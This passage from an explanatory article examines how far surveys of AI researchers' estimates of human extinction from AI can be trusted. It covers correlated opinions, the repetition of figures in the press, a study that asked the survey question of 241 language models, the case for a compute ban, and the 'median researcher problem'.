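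Some steps in the argument can be tested, however. Researchers can check whether methods for controlling AI systems stop working as the systems become more capable, and biologists can say how hard it would be to make a virus that kills everyone. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an automated attempt to build such a virus would probably fail, because every ingredient and condition has to be right and in the right order. A consensus on this question would need to include people with such knowledge, which most AI conference authors don't have.

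### Opinions from the same sources

The number of people who agree is also a poor guide to the truth if they all rely on the same information. AI researchers read many of the same papers and news stories, and some have read earlier surveys of AI researchers. This makes their combined opinion weaker evidence about AI, although a survey can measure that opinion just as well.

Averaging many guesses works because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes that everyone shares don't. Suppose any two respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of *n* respondents is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

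*n* ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (*n* − 1))

If the correlation between answers is 0.1, the 1,580 people in AI Impacts' latest round are equivalent to about ten independent people, and that number would hardly rise if a million people replied. If the correlation were only 0.01, they would be equivalent to about 94. Nobody has measured the true correlation for extinction estimates, but even a weak one would remove most of the advantage of a large sample.

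Public statements are even less independent. Shortly after Hubinger's estimate, the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. According to International Business Times, Hinton called it "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. NDTV left out the second remark and wrote that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". Hinton seems to have been judging a number already in circulation, and the survey had asked a broader question, so readers who see 10% attributed to Hubinger, Hinton and the median survey respondent may wrongly think that three sources have confirmed the figure.

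Other researchers gave much higher figures at about the same time. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. So researchers appear to agree on 10% partly because of which estimates people repeat.

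A survey can create some of this agreement on purpose. Saeri's panel members saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This can correct mistakes, since one member may point out a fact that others missed, but members may also change their answers just to match the group. First-round answers are therefore a better measure of what the experts thought independently, even if the final answers are more accurate.

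Kauk's study of language models is an extreme case of agreement that adds almost no evidence. In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general extinction question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model had to give a probability, a range and the most likely cause, and Kauk repeated every query five times. The median probability was 10%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers who answered the same question in 2023. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

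The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their close agreement is therefore less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had studied the subject separately. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may convey a consensus "that does not exist among humans".

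The models' answers may reflect a rough average of everything people have written about the risk, including the 10% median from the loss-of-control question and the higher personal estimates of well-known researchers. They probably don't come from one particular survey, because the median for the general question was 5% in 2023, and AI Impacts didn't publish the newer 10% until September 2026, after at least half the models were released.

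Simple repetition doesn't explain as well why more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. The more expensive models might reason better about the risk, or they might have absorbed more of what worried experts have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone does this, the 10% is best treated as a summary of human opinion with the disagreement removed. It could also feed back into the surveys if researchers who have no number in mind ask a chatbot for one.

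### Does a 5–10% median justify action?

Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, whatever the chance of a good outcome. They point out that governments strictly regulate risks, such as those in the nuclear industry, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. If they are right, it hardly matters that most researchers expect AI to turn out well.

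The two kinds of number may not be comparable, because engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while most of the AI estimates are quick answers to a survey question. But the argument doesn't depend on the 10% being accurate. If the true chance of extinction were a hundred times smaller, 0.1%, the expected death toll would still be eight million. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were much less worried than the AI experts, made AI their top priority for extra spending.

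Justifying a particular action is harder than justifying "some action". Scher and colleagues want to ban the training of AI systems above a certain amount of computing power, possibly for decades. The limit is about a quarter of what they estimate the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. They accept that the ban would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the ban would lower the risk. Lowering it from 10% to 1% might justify an enormous sacrifice, but the case would be much weaker if it fell only to 9.9%, especially if the ban created dangers of its own. AI Impacts asks researchers how large the risk is, but not how large it would be under such a ban.

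The median also depends on the precautions respondents expect. A researcher may answer 5% because she assumes that governments will regulate AI, and would have said 20% otherwise. Her 5% is not evidence that regulation is unnecessary. Another may answer 10% because she thinks nothing anyone does will change the outcome, so her higher number is a weaker argument for regulation than the first researcher's 5%.

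The respondents don't draw the same conclusion as Scher and colleagues. In December 2024, when their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 10%, only 9% preferred a much slower pace of development. One can reasonably reply that AI researchers know more about AI than about policy, and that a slowdown would hurt their careers. But anyone who sets aside their policy views for these reasons should be careful about relying on their extinction estimate, since it also depends on politics and respondents gave it just as quickly.

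### The median researcher problem

A different reason to question whether the middle of a field deserves this much attention comes from John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment. He argued in 2024 on the forum LessWrong that roughly average researchers, not the best ones, mostly determine which ideas spread in a field, and he called this the "median researcher problem".

Wentworth's main example is a field where most people understand statistics poorly. Some of them run many analyses and publish whichever one gives an impressive result. Only the few most competent researchers see the flaw. Everyone else finds the work convincing, cites it and teaches it to students, so bad methods spread. People warned about such practices long before psychologists and others discovered that many of their published findings didn't hold up when someone repeated the experiments, Wentworth points out, but the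 warnings changed little.

He concludes that a small community of unusually capable people can do better than a whole field, because better ideas spread within it, and that the wider field will mostly fail to notice. If he is right, the 5% and 10% medians may reflect which arguments a typical conference author can easily absorb more than which arguments are sound. The much higher estimates from AI safety specialists might then deserve more weight.

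Readers of the post raised several good objections. One suspected that the theory was self-serving, since Wentworth had used his own community, LessWrong, as his example of a superior one. Others thought that laboratory heads and famous researchers have far more influence than the median researcher. Another remembered a researcher who knew that work in his field was shaky but carried on because that was how people built careers. In that case the problem is incentives, and more competent researchers wouldn't necessarily solve it.

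Wentworth had also cited a gap in average intelligence between students in fields with reliable findings and those in fields without them. A commenter replied, and Wentworth agreed, that a field with a higher average usually also has more brilliant people at the top, so the gap fits equally well with the theory that the best researchers determine what spreads.

The most relevant objection for AI is that good work is easy to recognise in some fields. An average engineer can see whether a plane flies, and will copy whoever built it. Researchers who build AI systems can similarly recognise a better training method, because it produces a model that scores higher on tests. Nobody can test a theory about human extinction this way, so if Wentworth's problem affects AI research, it is more likely to affect opinions about extinction than about training methods.

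But the lack of tests is as much a problem for a small community as for a large field. People who discuss AI risk together may be spreading better arguments, or only arguments that suit them, and they have no test that would show which.

The 2023 survey provides a limited check on whether the best researchers see more or less danger than the median researcher. Highly cited respondents were about as worried as the rest. Wentworth could fairly reply that citations measure what typical researchers choose to spread, so highly cited researchers may not be especially competent.

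His argument is therefore a reason to be less confident in the median, but it doesn't imply that the true risk is higher. Safety specialists are more worried than conference authors, but superforecasters are less worried than AI specialists, and either could be the small group that judges the risk more accurately than the field does.
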